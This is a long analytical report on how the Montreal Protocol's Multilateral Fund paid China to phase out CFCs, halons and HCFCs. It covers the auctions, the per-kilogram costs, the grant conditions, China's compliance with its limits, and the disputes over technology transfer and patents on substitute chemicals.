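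### Bidding to close

The Committee paid China for the national cut, and the government used an annual auction to decide which firms would close and what each would receive. Each participating firm offered to close all or part of its production for a price in yuan per kilogram, weighted by ozone-depleting potential. The environment agency, which became the State Environmental Protection Administration (SEPA) in 1998, ranked the offers and accepted the cheapest ones until the year's money ran out. The winners received the price they had asked for.

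An invented auction with 30 million yuan to spend shows how this worked:

| Firm | Output it would close (tonnes) | Price asked (yuan per kg) | Total (million yuan) | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 500 | 10 | 5 | Yes |
| B | 1,000 | 15 | 15 | Yes |
| C | 500 | 20 | 10 | Yes |
| D | 800 | 30 | 24 | No |

The agency closes 2,000 tonnes of capacity at an average of 15 yuan per kilogram. If it had dealt with the firms in the order they applied, and D and A had applied first, it would have spent 29 million yuan to close 1,300 tonnes, or about 22 yuan per kilogram.

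The auction worked because the Chinese government set production quotas and reduced the total CFC quota each year. A firm could sell its quota to another producer or to the government, but it could not raise its output to make up for a closed plant. Waiting for a better price was also risky, because the total would be smaller the following year.

The auction probably gave firms less reason to bid close to their true costs than Zhao and Ortolano argue. A firm that receives whatever price it asks for does best by asking for slightly less than the most expensive winning offer. Firm A in the example could have asked for 19 yuan and still won. The auctions also took place every year in an industry with only a few dozen plants, so producers could learn from earlier results. But firms that inflated their bids still had to beat the other bidders, so they faced more pressure to keep prices down than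 factories that had negotiated their own grants.

Zhao and Ortolano found that projects under the old method usually ran late, while the halon and CFC cuts under the sector plans were on time. By 1999, China's production and consumption of halons were both about 44% below their 1995–1997 average, although the treaty required only a freeze at that level starting in 2002. CFC consumption was about 17% below its freeze level, and CFC production was only slightly below.

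The total phased out by the Fund's projects worldwide also rose sharply, from 46,158 ODP tonnes of production and use by the end of 1997 to 86,180 a year later. Halons made up more than half of the increase, and the later figure includes the first cuts under China's plan.

### The agreements and the closures of 2007

The funding amounts and approval dates below come from the Executive Committee's 1998 and 1999 reports. The results come from the World Bank's *CN ODS IV PHASE OUT PRJ*, the database entry for its Fourth ODS Project, which carried out the sector plans.

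| Agreement | Approved | Sum | Target | Result (ODP tonnes a year) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halons, production and use | November 1997 | $62 million | End halon-1211 by January 2006 and all halons by January 2010 | Production from 41,210 to 0; consumption from 34,187 to 0 |
| CFCs in car air conditioners | November 1998 | $7.7 million | None in new units after 2001 | From 1,201 to 0 |
| CFC production | March 1999 | $150 million | Close all capacity within ten years, later brought forward to July 2007 | From 50,351 to 0, apart from exempted uses |

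The three agreements account for about half of the $440 million the Fund eventually provided for the project, which ran from 1997 to 2013. The original contract had a limit of $100 million, but the total grew as the Bank and China added other industries, including foam, commercial refrigeration, medical aerosols and the production of two solvents. In foam, use of CFC-11 fell from 12,071 ODP tonnes in 2001 to zero. According to the World Bank, the whole project ended more than 100,000 tonnes of production and 110,000 tonnes of consumption.

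According to the World Bank, China closed its last six CFC plants on 1 July 2007, two and a half years before the treaty's deadline. A UNEP press release from that day, reproduced in Pick-upau's *A contribution to avert a global health catastrophe* (2007), says five of the six closed. The remaining production, about 550 tonnes a year compared with a peak of 55,000 tonnes in 1998, was for asthma inhalers. The two accounts can be reconciled because the World Bank's target excluded essential uses that the treaty exempted. Another 31 factories making CFCs or halons had already shut.

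The World Bank lists an accelerated phaseout of CFCs and halons as part of the project, so donors paid some of the cost of China's early finish.

### What a kilogram cost

Dividing $440 million by the 210,000 tonnes of production and consumption gives an average of about $2.10 per kilogram. The World Bank's figures for both the funding and the tonnage vary. Its database lists a grant of $350 million, which would reduce the average to $1.67. The same entry gives production baselines that add up to 153,006 ODP tonnes, about 50% more than the "more than 100,000" in its summary. Using that production total with the full $440 million also gives an average of $1.67.

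A larger problem with adding production to consumption is that it counts a kilogram of CFC twice if a Chinese plant made it and a Chinese refrigerator factory used it. If we count only consumption, the price was $4.00 per kilogram. That is probably closer to what most people mean by the cost of getting rid of a kilogram, although it leaves out production for export.

However, these are annual quantities, and a plant that closes stops making CFCs that year and every year after. If it would otherwise have run for another ten years at the same rate, $2.10 prevented the production or use of ten kilograms, at 21 cents per kilogram.

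Prices also varied a great deal between industries. These are the Fund's worldwide approvals from November 1997 to November 1998, including the agencies' fees:

| Industry | Money approved ($ million) | Consumption to be ended (ODP tonnes) | Cost per ODP kg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halons | 26.1 | 16,466 | $1.59 |
| Aerosols | 3.2 | 1,839 | $1.73 |
| Foam | 76.0 | 11,766 | $6.46 |
| Solvents | 5.4 | 579 | $9.34 |
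| Refrigeration | 87.4 | 6,340 | $13.78 |

The halon money also paid to end a similar amount of production, so the real difference was even larger. Halons look so cheap partly because the unit counts each kilogram of halon-1211 as three, since it destroys three times as much ozone as CFC-11.

China's agreements follow the same pattern. The halon plan cost $0.82 per ODP kilogram of production and consumption combined, and the CFC agreement cost $2.98 per kilogram of production. Ending the use of CFCs in car air conditioners cost $6.41 per kilogram. The average of $2.10 is therefore a poor guide to what the next industry would cost, because much of the total came from closing chemical plants, where a single contract could remove thousands of tonnes.

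The average also leaves out costs that the Fund did not pay. Small foam makers that never received a grant still eventually had to change their materials, and local bureaus had to inspect them.

### What would have happened without payment

The official evaluations do not settle this. The World Bank's 2013 completion report and an independent review in 2015 both rated the project's results "highly satisfactory", which mainly shows that China met the targets. The completion report also rated the risk to those results "negligible", a judgement that looked complacent after illegal CFC-11 was found in 2018. UNEP's *Report of the 11th Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* records that China, at the 1999 meeting in Beijing, credited donors and the Fund with helping it freeze CFC production and use on time. But a country hosting its donors and hoping for more grants would probably thank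 them anyway.

Zhao and Ortolano, who interviewed Chinese officials and factory managers in the late 1990s, call the Fund the dominant incentive for compliance. This fits the government's 1996 statement that it would meet the Protocol's requirements provided it received sufficient funds and technology, although that statement was also a bargaining position.

China had the Fund's money before and after 1997, but its halon and CFC output fell only after the sector plans began. The plans added national quotas, auctions, payment by results and local inspection. The treaty's first binding limit, the CFC freeze of July 1999, took effect in the same period. So money alone had not been enough to bring output down, and it is impossible to say exactly how much each of the other changes contributed.

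Some firms would have given up CFCs without a grant. Refrigerator makers wanted to sell in Europe, and at their urging China created an environmental label in 1993 for models that used little or no CFC. By July 1998, 27 of China's refrigerator makers, which numbered fewer than 40, had the label, and it brought them sales at home and abroad. Some of these firms may also have received grants, in which case the Fund was partly paying for a change that the market already rewarded.

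The government also sometimes required cuts without offering compensation. Local bureaus made small foreign-owned foam firms, such as those that had moved from Hong Kong to Guangzhou, reduce their CFC use even though the Fund's rules made these firms ineligible for grants. The government would probably have been less willing to treat its own chemical producers this way. Many of their plants were new, and the chemical industry's ministry had opposed joining the Protocol partly because it feared closures. Demand was also growing, as Chinese producers found new customers in South-East Asia after developed countries stopped making CFCs and halons.

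China's response to controls on methyl bromide, a pesticide, gives some idea of how it acted when the terms were worse. By 2003 it had still not ratified the amendments that control the chemical. The agriculture ministry and the state tobacco monopoly opposed ratification because nobody had shown that the alternatives would work in Chinese conditions. China wanted help testing them before it committed itself, but it could not receive more money for demonstration projects until it ratified. This suggests that China was unwilling to accept a limit before it had both a workable substitute and help paying for it.

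The payments therefore probably mattered most for the CFC and halon producers, and least for exporters of refrigerators. The value of the CFC agreement depends on how much longer the plants would have run without it. At the 1997 rate of output, the $150 million comes to $2.98 per kilogram of avoided production if it brought the closures forward by one year, $0.60 if by five years and $0.30 if by ten. The donors would have wasted their money only if China would have closed the plants on the same dates anyway, which seems unlikely given that it had overshot its own production target by 94%.

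## The larger payments for ending HCFCs

In September 2007, two months after China closed its CFC plants, the parties brought forward the deadlines for phasing out the HCFCs that had replaced CFCs. The Fund then had to negotiate with China again. The new grants cost much more per unit of ozone damage avoided, and the grant for closing factories had conditions meant to stop production from moving elsewhere.

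### The 2007 decision

The 2007 decision brought the developing countries' freeze forward from 2016 to 2013 and added a series of cuts.

| Date | Old limit | New limit |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | None | Freeze at the 2009–2010 average |
| 2015 | None | 10% below that average |
| 2020 | Freeze at the 2015 level | 35% below |
| 2025 | Freeze at the 2015 level | 67.5% below |
| 2030 | Freeze at the 2015 level | 97.5% below, with the rest for servicing and a few special uses |
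| 2040 | Zero | Zero |

If China had produced HCFCs at its baseline of 29,122 ODP tonnes a year from 2013 to the end of 2039, as the old rules allowed, it would have made 27 years' worth. The new rules allow only about 11.6 years' worth, so China gave up about 448,000 ODP tonnes of production. The real loss was probably larger because the old rules would have let China keep expanding production until 2015.

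The parties chose the new baseline in 2007 but based it on output in 2009 and 2010, so producers had up to three years to raise their future limits by making more HCFCs.

In return, the parties instructed the Executive Committee to pay all agreed incremental costs of the faster schedule, for both producers and users. They also told it to change its rules on factories built after 1995 and on firms converting for a second time. These changes mattered to China because its industry had grown quickly. With the changes, donors could pay for the same factory twice, first to replace CFCs with HCFCs and then to replace the HCFCs.

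The schedule could not work without China. The country made 92% of the HCFCs produced in developing countries, according to UNEP's *UN to Support China to Phase out Ozone-Depleting Substances* (2013). Other developing countries bought nearly half of China's output, according to a World Bank official (2013), and more than 130 of them had their own programmes to use less. Those programmes would be easier if Chinese supply shrank at the same time. By 2018 China was making about 90% of the world's supply, according to the World Bank's *China HCFC Phaseout Project Stage II* (2018), and using about 60% of the HCFCs that went into new products and servicing.

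### One agreement for users and another for producers

The Committee first funded cuts in the use of HCFCs, granting China $265 million in July 2011 to reduce its use by 2015, as reported in *China receives 265 million USD from the Multilateral Fund*, a news item from the International Institute of Refrigeration (IIR). The grant was meant to end 3,320 ODP tonnes of consumption, according to a Fund statement reproduced by Pick-upau (2011). That was 45,000 tonnes of actual chemical, or about 17% of China's controlled use.

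The treaty required China to cut HCFCs to only 10% below their 2009–2010 average by 2015. But Chinese demand was still growing, so China probably had to undo several years of growth just to get back to that average. China met its 2015 target, according to UNDP's *Bigger Plans for the Stronger Ozone Protection*.

The agreement with producers followed in April 2013. It offered China up to $385 million to end all HCFC production for controlled uses by 2030. UNEP's announcement mistakenly gave the maximum as $380 million. The agreement's second paragraph sets it at $385 million, according to the *Assessment of the Funding Requirement for the Replenishment of the Multilateral Fund* (2026) by the treaty's Technology and Economic Assessment Panel (TEAP). ACHR News' *Agreement Will Eliminate China's Production of HCFCs* (2013) and other reports from the time also give $385 million. The first stage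 was worth $95 million over four years and covered the 2013 freeze and the 10% cut.

These prices look very different depending on whether they are measured by ozone damage or by weight:

| Agreement | Sum | ODP tonnes a year | Cost per ODP kg | Cost per kg of chemical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFC production (1999) | $150 million | 50,351 | $2.98 | About $3 |
| HCFC use, first stage (2011) | $265 million | 3,320 | $79.82 | $5.89 |
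| HCFC production, all stages (2013) | Up to $385 million | 29,122 | Up to $13.22 | Up to about $0.92 |

(The last figure assumes the same mix of HCFCs as in UNEP's announcement, where 4.3 million tonnes of chemical equals 300,000 ODP tonnes.)

A kilogram of HCFC does much less damage to the ozone layer than a kilogram of CFC, but a factory still needs new equipment to stop using HCFCs. The 2011 grant came to $5.89 per kilogram of chemical, in line with what the Fund had paid to end CFC use in foam, so donors got far less ozone protection for their money.

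Part of the case for paying was that HCFCs also warm the climate. The Chinese government estimated that the production agreement would prevent 8 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent by 2030. At that estimate, $385 million comes to less than five cents a tonne, which would be very cheap.

That estimate is too generous. It seems to assume strong growth. If China had simply kept producing at its baseline, the treaty's steps would have avoided about 192,000 ODP tonnes by the end of 2030, compared with the 300,000 that the government claimed. The estimate also leaves out the warming caused by substitutes. Eight billion tonnes divided by 4.3 million tonnes of HCFCs gives a warming effect of about 1,860 times that of carbon dioxide, which is roughly the effect of the HCFCs alone. An air-conditioner maker that replaced an HCFC with a strongly warming HFC would have cancelled much of the benefit.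 Finally, the estimate counts cuts that the users' grants helped bring about as results of the producers' agreement.

### What the conditions were meant to stop

China agreed to dismantle its closed production lines. Shrinking supply was likely to raise the price of HCFCs, which would have tempted owners to restart any lines left intact. According to the official statement quoted in UN News' *UN to support China in ending production of ozone-depleting substances by 2030*, the promise covered lines "producing only HCFCs for uses controlled under the Montreal Protocol", which apparently excluded lines that also made HCFCs for other purposes.

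Those other purposes mattered because the Protocol does not limit feedstock use, in which a chemical is the raw material for another chemical. China uses large amounts of HCFC-22, the same substance used in air conditioners, to make PTFE, the plastic in non-stick pans. Without a further condition, a factory could have taken money for ending its refrigerant production, kept the same equipment running and sold everything to plastics makers. China therefore promised that plants receiving money would not switch to feedstock production.

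This stopped the Fund from paying for a closure that never happened, but it did not limit the feedstock industry as a whole, because a company that received no grant could still expand. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, also complained in its statement *Montreal Protocol deal with China will keep eight billion tonnes* that the deal did not require every plant to destroy HFC-23, a by-product of making HCFC-22.

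China also had to retire idle production capacity. If an industry can make 100 tonnes a year but makes only 70, and the Fund pays to close a plant that makes 10, the remaining plants can use their idle capacity to replace those 10 tonnes at once. China's national quotas were supposed to prevent this, but quotas depend on inspectors, whereas a dismantled plant cannot produce anything. The $385 million covered both idle and working capacity, so the owners of idle plants should not have been able to ask for more money later.

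Before releasing further money, the Fund had to verify China's progress, much as it had under the CFC agreement. From the Committee's 68th meeting onwards, the separate agreement on HCFC use, published by UNIDO, also required the government to confirm that it had an enforceable system of licences and quotas that could keep the country within its limits. China had to submit requests for more than $5 million twelve weeks before a meeting, which gave the Fund's staff time to check them.

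The agreement's last condition was that the Fund would subtract from later grants any interest China earned on earlier ones. The Fund paid in large instalments, and if China had left $20 million in a bank for a year at 3%, for example, it would have earned $600,000. Because the Fund subtracted this interest, China gained nothing by delaying the work.

### Bargaining over the second stage

In the second stage, China requested $118.2 million to end HCFCs in industrial and commercial refrigeration. China and the Committee settled on $89.1 million, about 25% less.

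The Fund's guidelines set a price per kilogram for converting factories in each industry, but the Committee can agree to less. TEAP compared the guideline prices with what the Committee had approved in the past:

| Industry | Guideline price per kg | Past average, China | Past average, 14 other countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial and commercial refrigeration | $15.21 | $6.97 | $14.57 |
| Home air conditioning | $7.15 | $4.74 | $10.05 |

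The phaseout was much cheaper per kilogram in China in both industries. China's factories are large, so the cost of a new production line is spread over far more chemical. Hard bargaining probably helped too, since a small saving per kilogram in China saves donors millions of dollars. The Committee also approved China's second-stage plan at a lower funding level than the first, and TEAP notes that China's funding has fallen considerably across industries.

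The second stage also included insulating foam. In December 2016 the Committee approved a plan to end HCFCs in polyurethane foam by the end of 2025, according to the World Bank's *Resettlement Policy Framework* (2017).

China may receive much less than the $385 million maximum for ending HCFC production. By May 2026 the Committee had approved $162 million, the original $95 million plus another $67 million. Another $47.08 million, including the agency's fees, is planned for the third stage, and the Fund's business plan lists half of that for 2026–2028. If nothing is added, China will receive about $207 million after those fees, or 54% of the maximum. The Committee could still approve more, but it is misleading to treat the $385 million as money that China has received.

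### Whether China is meeting its limits

China's production of the three main HCFCs has stayed well below the treaty's limits in every year from 2016 to 2024. These totals come from adding up the production figures that TEAP gives for each chemical:

| Year | Production (ODP tonnes) | Below baseline | Cut required |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 22,475 | 23% | 10% |
| 2019 | 20,516 | 30% | 10% |
| 2020 | 16,084 | 45% | 35% |
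| 2022 | 15,133 | 48% | 35% |
| 2024 | 11,432 | 61% | 35% |

Production of HCFC-141b, which is mainly used in foam, fell by 77% between 2016 and 2024, while production of HCFC-22 fell by only a third. Independent verification confirmed that China complied in 2024.

The next step was harder, because China had to cut output by another 17% in a single year to meet a limit of about 9,465 ODP tonnes a year from 2025. Its 2024 production of HCFC-22 alone would have slightly exceeded that limit. China's national plan for 2025–2030 adopts the treaty's 67.5% cut in production for 2025 and sets a 73.2% cut in use, according to Climate Cooperation China, an information service run for the International Climate Initiative. Both cuts rise to 97.5% by 2030.

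The evidence on China's compliance in 2025 is encouraging but incomplete. Five countries missed that year's 67.5% cut in consumption, according to a June 2026 briefing (EIA 2026). One was the Central African Republic, and the other four had agreed plans to end HCFCs completely. China cannot be one of the five, because its approved plans do not yet go that far. However, only 100 of the 144 countries required to report had done so by then, and the briefing covers consumption, whereas cutting production is harder for China.

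India and South Korea provide a rough comparison for judging how much the payments contributed, because neither has an agreement that pays it to close HCFC plants. The Fund urged South Korea not to ask for money. India asked for a technical audit of its producers, but the Committee had still not agreed to one by December 2025. By 2024, India had cut production to 43% below its baseline and South Korea to 42% below. Both met the required 35% cut, so a country can comply without a buyout of its producers.

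But China made deeper cuts, and it supplied many other countries as well as itself. The Fund was also paying India and other customers to use less, which reduced demand for Indian producers' output. The comparison suggests that China would probably have made some of its cuts without the production grants, but not that it would have cut as deeply.

Exports are another concern. Developing countries as a group have produced more HCFCs than they consumed every year since 2014, and the excess totalled 19,976 ODP tonnes by 2024, according to EIA (2025). That is enough to supply all of them for 1.7 years at the 2025 limit. The excess may include legal sales to developed countries, but also shipments that no importing country recorded. China makes about 86% of the group's HCFCs, so it probably produced most of the excess.

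China has also begun to ban remaining uses. From 1 July 2026, manufacturers may no longer use HCFCs to make extruded polystyrene (XPS) foam, a stiff board that insulates buildings and cold stores. The ban includes mixtures that contain HCFCs, and local environmental authorities must enforce it, according to Climate Cooperation China's *Ministry of Ecology and Environment bans ozone-depleting substances in insulation foam production*. The ban followed a decade of grants and other support for converting factories. This sequence makes sense because a ban protects the firms that have converted from competitors who would otherwise keep using the older chemicals.

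### What China could still receive

China still uses HCFCs in home air conditioners, in industrial and commercial cooling equipment, and in servicing. TEAP estimated in May 2026 what it would cost to end these uses. Its low estimate uses the prices that China accepted in the past, and its high estimate uses the guideline prices. TEAP combined China with other countries in the high estimate, so China's part of it below is worked out from the same quantities:

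| Remaining use in China | Low estimate ($ million) | High estimate ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial and commercial cooling | 94 | 206 |
| Home air conditioning | 66 | 100 |
| Servicing | 144 | 144 |
| Total before adjustments | 305 | 450 |
| Total after adjustments | 308 | 443 |

The adjustments take 15% off the money for manufacturers, because the Fund does not pay for developed-country owners' share of a factory. They then add 9.6% for the agencies' fees. TEAP assumes that 90% of the money will be needed in 2027–2029, or between $277 million and $399 million for China. China's HCFC producers would receive another $23.5 million in those years.

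Even the low estimate may be too high. TEAP considered using the prices from China's second-stage agreements but decided it needed the parties' guidance first, because the change would have had "a very large impact" on the total. China's negotiators will presumably prefer the guideline prices. The parties can also set a budget smaller than TEAP's estimate, in which case some of the money may come later or not at all.

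### China's share of the money and the results

The main grants described so far add up to at least $956 million in approvals for China:

| Grant | $ million |
|---|---|
| CFCs, halons and solvents, through the World Bank's 1997–2013 project | 440 |
| HCFC use, first stage | 265 |
| HCFC production, approved so far | 162 |
| Industrial and commercial refrigeration, second stage | 89 |
| Total | 956 |

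The $956 million approved for China is about 21% of the $4.49 billion that the Committee had approved for all countries by the end of 2025. China's real share is higher, because the $956 million leaves out most of the early factory projects and the second-stage plans for foam and other industries. Payments across the whole Fund had reached 87% of approvals, and at that rate China would have received about $830 million.

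China's share of the results is larger. The World Bank's project alone ended about 210,000 ODP tonnes of production and consumption, or 41% of the worldwide total counted by the Fund. The project accounts for at least 49% of the 204,536 ODP tonnes of production that completed projects had ended by December 2024. Neither figure includes China's HCFC cuts.

China's own total of more than 628,000 tonnes since 1991 can't be used for this comparison. It is larger than the Fund's total for the world, probably because China counts tonnes without adjusting for how much ozone each chemical destroys. China's total may also include cuts that the Fund did not pay for.

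The missing grants would have to total almost $900 million for China's share of the money to match even the 41%. If they total less, donors got more ozone protection per dollar in China than in the rest of the developing world. The main reason is that China had large chemical plants to close, while many smaller countries needed separate programmes to train technicians and control imports.

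## What technology China received and what it built itself

Before they joined the Protocol, China and India had asked for technology as well as money. The money came under contracts with fixed sums and deadlines, but the treaty's promise on technology was vague, and private companies owned the patents. Foreign equipment and advice helped many Chinese factories stop using ozone-depleting chemicals. Chinese companies relied mostly on their own research, low costs and a large home market to make the substitutes.

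### What Article 10A promises

The parties added Article 10A to the treaty in London in 1990. According to UNEP's *Article 10A*, each party must take "every practicable step" to ensure that the best available substitutes and related technologies reach developing countries quickly, under "fair and most favourable conditions".

This duty falls on governments, but companies such as DuPont owned the technology. The article does not require a government to make a company sell a licence. It also sets no maximum price and does not specify who decides whether an offer is fair. A government that had only encouraged its companies to negotiate could argue that it had done everything practicable.

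The same wording appears in UNEP's *Some Language for consideration by the Parties regarding Transfer of Technology* (1990), a draft dated 25 June, so the parties did not weaken these promises in the final days of the talks. India had wanted technology transfer to be mandatory. Richard Benedick, the American negotiator, recalled that industrialised countries saw this demand as "environmental blackmail". An opinion article in The Hindu, an Indian newspaper, claims that the demand failed after China softened its position.

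The Fund could pay for patents and royalties, but only if the owner was willing to sell and the Executive Committee accepted the price. The Committee conceded in a progress report that its funding policies might not always cover the terms of a freely negotiated technology transfer, according to Jha and Hoffmann, in *Achieving Objectives of Multilateral Environmental Agreements*, a collection of case studies for the UN's trade and development body.

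### How technology reached Chinese firms

Technology reached China through equipment bought with grants, licences, training, and ventures with foreign companies.

| Channel | Chinese example | What changed | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plant and equipment bought with a grant | Xi'an Jinzu Modern, a chemical company | New plant to make HFC-134a, which replaces CFC-12 | $17 million |
| Licence | Cigarette factories | Carbon dioxide instead of CFC-11 to puff up tobacco | $100,000–120,000 per machine |
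| Training and advice | Help with carrying out the first HCFC production agreement | Management and policy for cutting HCFC output | About $4.75 million |
| Joint venture | 3F Zhonghao with Chemours, a DuPont spin-off | Production of HFO-1234yf, which replaces HFC-134a | Commercial terms |

The Xi'an plant could make 5,000 tonnes of HFC-134a a year. *Technological Change in the Production Sector Under the Montreal Protocol* (Seidel, Ye and Andersen, 2015) reports that China paid for the plant out of the $150 million it received for closing its CFC plants, and that the Chinese company used its own patents.

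Factories that used the chemicals depended more on outside help. Haier, the refrigerator maker, began working with UNIDO in 1995 to stop using CFCs. *China's story of eliminating Freon*, a report by the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN, credits UNIDO's refrigerator and air-conditioner projects with ending the use of more than 10,000 tonnes of ozone-depleting substances and improving energy efficiency by up to 12%.

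Many of these conversions avoided the patented refrigerants. Chinese household refrigerators now run mainly on isobutane, a hydrocarbon, while HFC-134a accounts for less than 6% of output, mostly for export, according to ChemRadar, a chemical trade site. At Yantai Moon, a Chinese company, UNDP demonstrated a refrigeration system that uses ammonia and carbon dioxide instead of HCFC-22.

**Licences.** Cigarette makers used CFC-11 to expand tobacco leaves, so that each cigarette needed less tobacco. A patented process could do this with carbon dioxide, and the Committee included money for licences in its plan for the Chinese industry, according to *Patents and the Role of the Multilateral Fund* (Seidel and Ye, 2015), a paper for the Center for Climate and Energy Solutions, an American non-profit. UNIDO's *Project Completion Report for Tobacco Sector Plan for CFC-11 Phase-out In China* lists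 73 production lines for dismantling in 58 factories. Licences for 73 machines would have cost $7.3 million to $8.8 million, but the actual cost was probably lower because some factories switched to a different process.

Seidel and Ye found only a few projects worldwide in which the Fund had explicitly paid for a licence. Some technologies had never been patented or were no longer under patent. In other cases the owner had not filed for a patent in the country concerned, or had included the cost of the licence in the price of its equipment. The Fund also preferred proven technology and tried to keep factories at roughly their existing technical level, so it avoided the newest inventions.

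A licence also did not guarantee that the technology would work. In several countries, the Fund paid $50,000 per machine for a German company's method of making soft foam with liquid carbon dioxide. Many of the factories ran into technical problems and used methylene chloride, a toxic solvent, instead. The Committee then stopped approving projects that relied on the method.

**Training.** The head of the Chinese appliance makers' trade association told CGTN that UNIDO arranged trips abroad for the manufacturers and helped them write their applications to the Fund. Technical assistance and policy work took up 5% of the grant under the $95 million first stage of the HCFC production agreement. The World Bank expected the project's results to last largely because of this work.

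**Joint ventures.** HFO-1234yf is one of the hydrofluoroolefins (HFOs), which break down quickly in the air and cause very little warming. By 2015 Chemours and 3F Zhonghao were already making it in China and planned to expand. The French company Arkema intended to start production at its own Chinese plant in 2016. So both foreign companies brought their technology to China without giving up control of it.

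### Why foreign companies would not sell

The best evidence of refusals comes from India, which had the same treaty rights as China. In the 1990s Indian CFC producers wanted to make HFC-134a, which DuPont, Britain's ICI and France's Elf-Atochem then largely controlled, according to *A case of myopia?* in the Indian environmental magazine *Down To Earth*.

Jha and Hoffmann report that one multinational quoted an Indian company $25 million for HFC-134a technology. Indian producers thought it was worth at most $8 million, assuming that HFC-134a would sell for $4.50 a kilogram. When the price fell to $3 in 1997, they lowered their limit to $2 million.

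For a plant the size of the one in Xi'an, the quoted fee of $25 million would add $1 to the cost of each kilogram produced in the first five years, or a third of the 1997 price, while a $2 million fee would add eight cents. The quoted fee was also $8 million more than the grant money China spent on the entire Xi'an plant.

The supplier offered either to take a majority stake in a joint venture or to sell a licence that restricted exports. The Indian company rejected both offers.

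The owners wanted to recover their research costs and feared that Indian companies would compete with them in India and abroad. New chemicals were also central to their plans. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) argues that international controls offered DuPont more profitable markets just as CFCs became less profitable. Selling the process cheaply would have undercut the main commercial benefit DuPont expected from the treaty.

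The Fund did little to close the gap. Donors would pay for a country to develop its own technology only if it promised never to ask for money to buy technology for the same industry. According to Jha and Hoffmann, India and China both considered this too risky, so they paid for the research themselves. Two Indian producers hired a national laboratory in 1993–1994 to develop a process. One of them, SRF, began making HFC-134a in 2006.

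In 2015 SRF agreed to buy DuPont's medical-grade HFC-134a business, including the know-how, for $20 million, according to BioSpectrum's *SRF buys Dupont's pharma propellant business* (2015). By then SRF was an established producer and no longer depended on DuPont for the basic process.

How much the patents themselves delayed developing countries is disputed. Jha and Hoffmann expected most of them to last beyond 2010, the deadline for ending CFCs. Almost two decades later, Seidel and Ye argued that many had expired before developing countries had to make large cuts. DuPont filed the first production patent in 1980, so it had expired by about 2000. But a patent filed in 1992 could last until 2012, and many later patents covered catalysts and other improvements that made production cheaper. The basic process was therefore out of patent in time, though some of the best versions were probably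 still protected.

China developed its own way to make HFC-227ea, a substitute for halon in fire extinguishers, but an American company had filed a patent in China in 1995 covering the chemical's use. Jha and Hoffmann report that the patent would keep the Chinese producers from selling their product.

The HFC-134a process from Xi'an also faced a patent complaint in the United States. INEOS Fluor, whose parent had bought ICI's chemical business, filed it against Sinochem's Xi'an company, according to an investigation notice from the US International Trade Commission (USITC). Seidel and colleagues identify the Xi'an company as the source of the patents behind the grant-funded plant.

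### Patents on the next refrigerant

The same argument returned when countries began negotiating limits on HFCs. Developing countries complained that two companies held most of the patents on HFOs, and they wanted the issue settled before agreeing to any limits, according to *Resolving the IPR Issue During HFC Phase-Down* (2016), a paper from the Centre for Science and Environment, an Indian research group. Down To Earth's *A monopoly like none other* counts 107 patents filed in India by Honeywell, DuPont, Arkema and similar companies.

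Seidel and Ye searched patent databases for HFO-1234yf and found more than 800 filings published between 2002 and September 2015, of which 125 were in China.

| Company or institute | Filings for HFO-1234yf |
|---|---|
| Honeywell | 163 |
| Arkema | 146 |
| DuPont | 87 |
| Daikin | 49 |
| Asahi Glass | 46 |
| Mexichem | 10 |
| Xi'an Modern Chemistry Research Institute | 7 |

On these figures, Honeywell and Arkema made about 38% of the filings, so "most" is an exaggeration for this chemical. But the number of patents is a poor measure of how much control they give. A process patent covers one way of making a chemical, and a competitor can look for another, as several Chinese institutes and companies had done by 2015. An application patent covers a use of the chemical, whoever makes it. Honeywell had filed one in China and elsewhere for uses that included car air conditioning, so a Chinese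 producer with its own process might still have needed Honeywell's permission to sell to carmakers.

Honeywell's competitors and European carmakers challenged the patent. European authorities ruled it invalid, but it was still in force in 2015 while Honeywell appealed. About 7 million cars were expected to be using the refrigerant by the end of that year.

Cooling Post's *Patents no barrier to HFC phase-down* reports that an American industry group denied that patents were stopping anyone from adopting the new refrigerants. Seidel and colleagues largely agree, because companies usually license patents to one another or include the cost in the price of the chemical. This answers the complaint about access better than the one about price, because a buyer can get the refrigerant but still pays the patent owner's markup.

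Some patent owners let others use their technology for free. In 2011 Daikin offered developing countries free use of several patents on HFC-32, a refrigerant for air conditioners that causes less warming than many other HFCs. In 2015 it opened 93 patents to manufacturers everywhere. Daikin also sells air conditioners, so it could benefit if the whole industry adopted the same refrigerant, while a company that sells only the refrigerant has less reason to let others use its patents for free.

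The cost of technology remains a problem for poorer countries. James George, UNDP's acting representative in China, called the technology transfer needed to make new cooling equipment locally "a major economic hurdle" (George 2026, *Opening Remarks by Mr. James George at the 2026 Ozone2Climate Technology Roundtable*).

### How Chinese companies came to dominate

In 1986 factories in developed countries made about 95% of the world's CFCs. By 2023 China made 85% of the world's HFCs, measured by their warming effect (Bai, Chen and colleagues, 2026, *China's growing halogenated gas emissions and banks over 1980‒2024*). China also makes most of the world's HCFCs and exports roughly half of its combined HFC and HCFC output. Chinese manufacturers also became leading exporters of air conditioners and refrigerators, which gave the chemical plants large customers at home.

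Not much of the new HFC-134a output came from foreign-owned or licensed plants, which suggests that foreign technology was not the main cause of the growth. Production in developing countries took off around 2005, when the first process patents had expired, and Seidel and colleagues found that much of it was locally owned. Sinochem, a state-owned company, had three Chinese patents of its own for making the chemical. Seidel and colleagues also list ten producers of HFC-32 operating in 2015, nine in China and one in Japan.

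The timing does not prove that patents had been holding China back, because demand for HFCs was also growing quickly in those years. China's "own research" could also draw on foreign knowledge. Patent applicants have to publish how their inventions work, so Chinese chemists could study foreign processes long before they were free to use them.

The Fund's direct contribution was small. ChemRadar's figures imply that China used more than 70,000 tonnes of HFC-134a in 2023, so the Xi'an plant at its original size could have supplied at most 7% of that.

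India had access to the same published patents and received $82 million for closing its CFC plants, but by 2015 it had only one producer of HFC-134a, with a capacity of 17,000 tonnes a year. Neither the grants nor the expired patents can therefore explain China's lead on their own. Seidel and colleagues point to China's cheap raw materials, low energy prices and concentration of chemical expertise. The grace period also helped, because Chinese producers could keep expanding while those in rich countries had to close.

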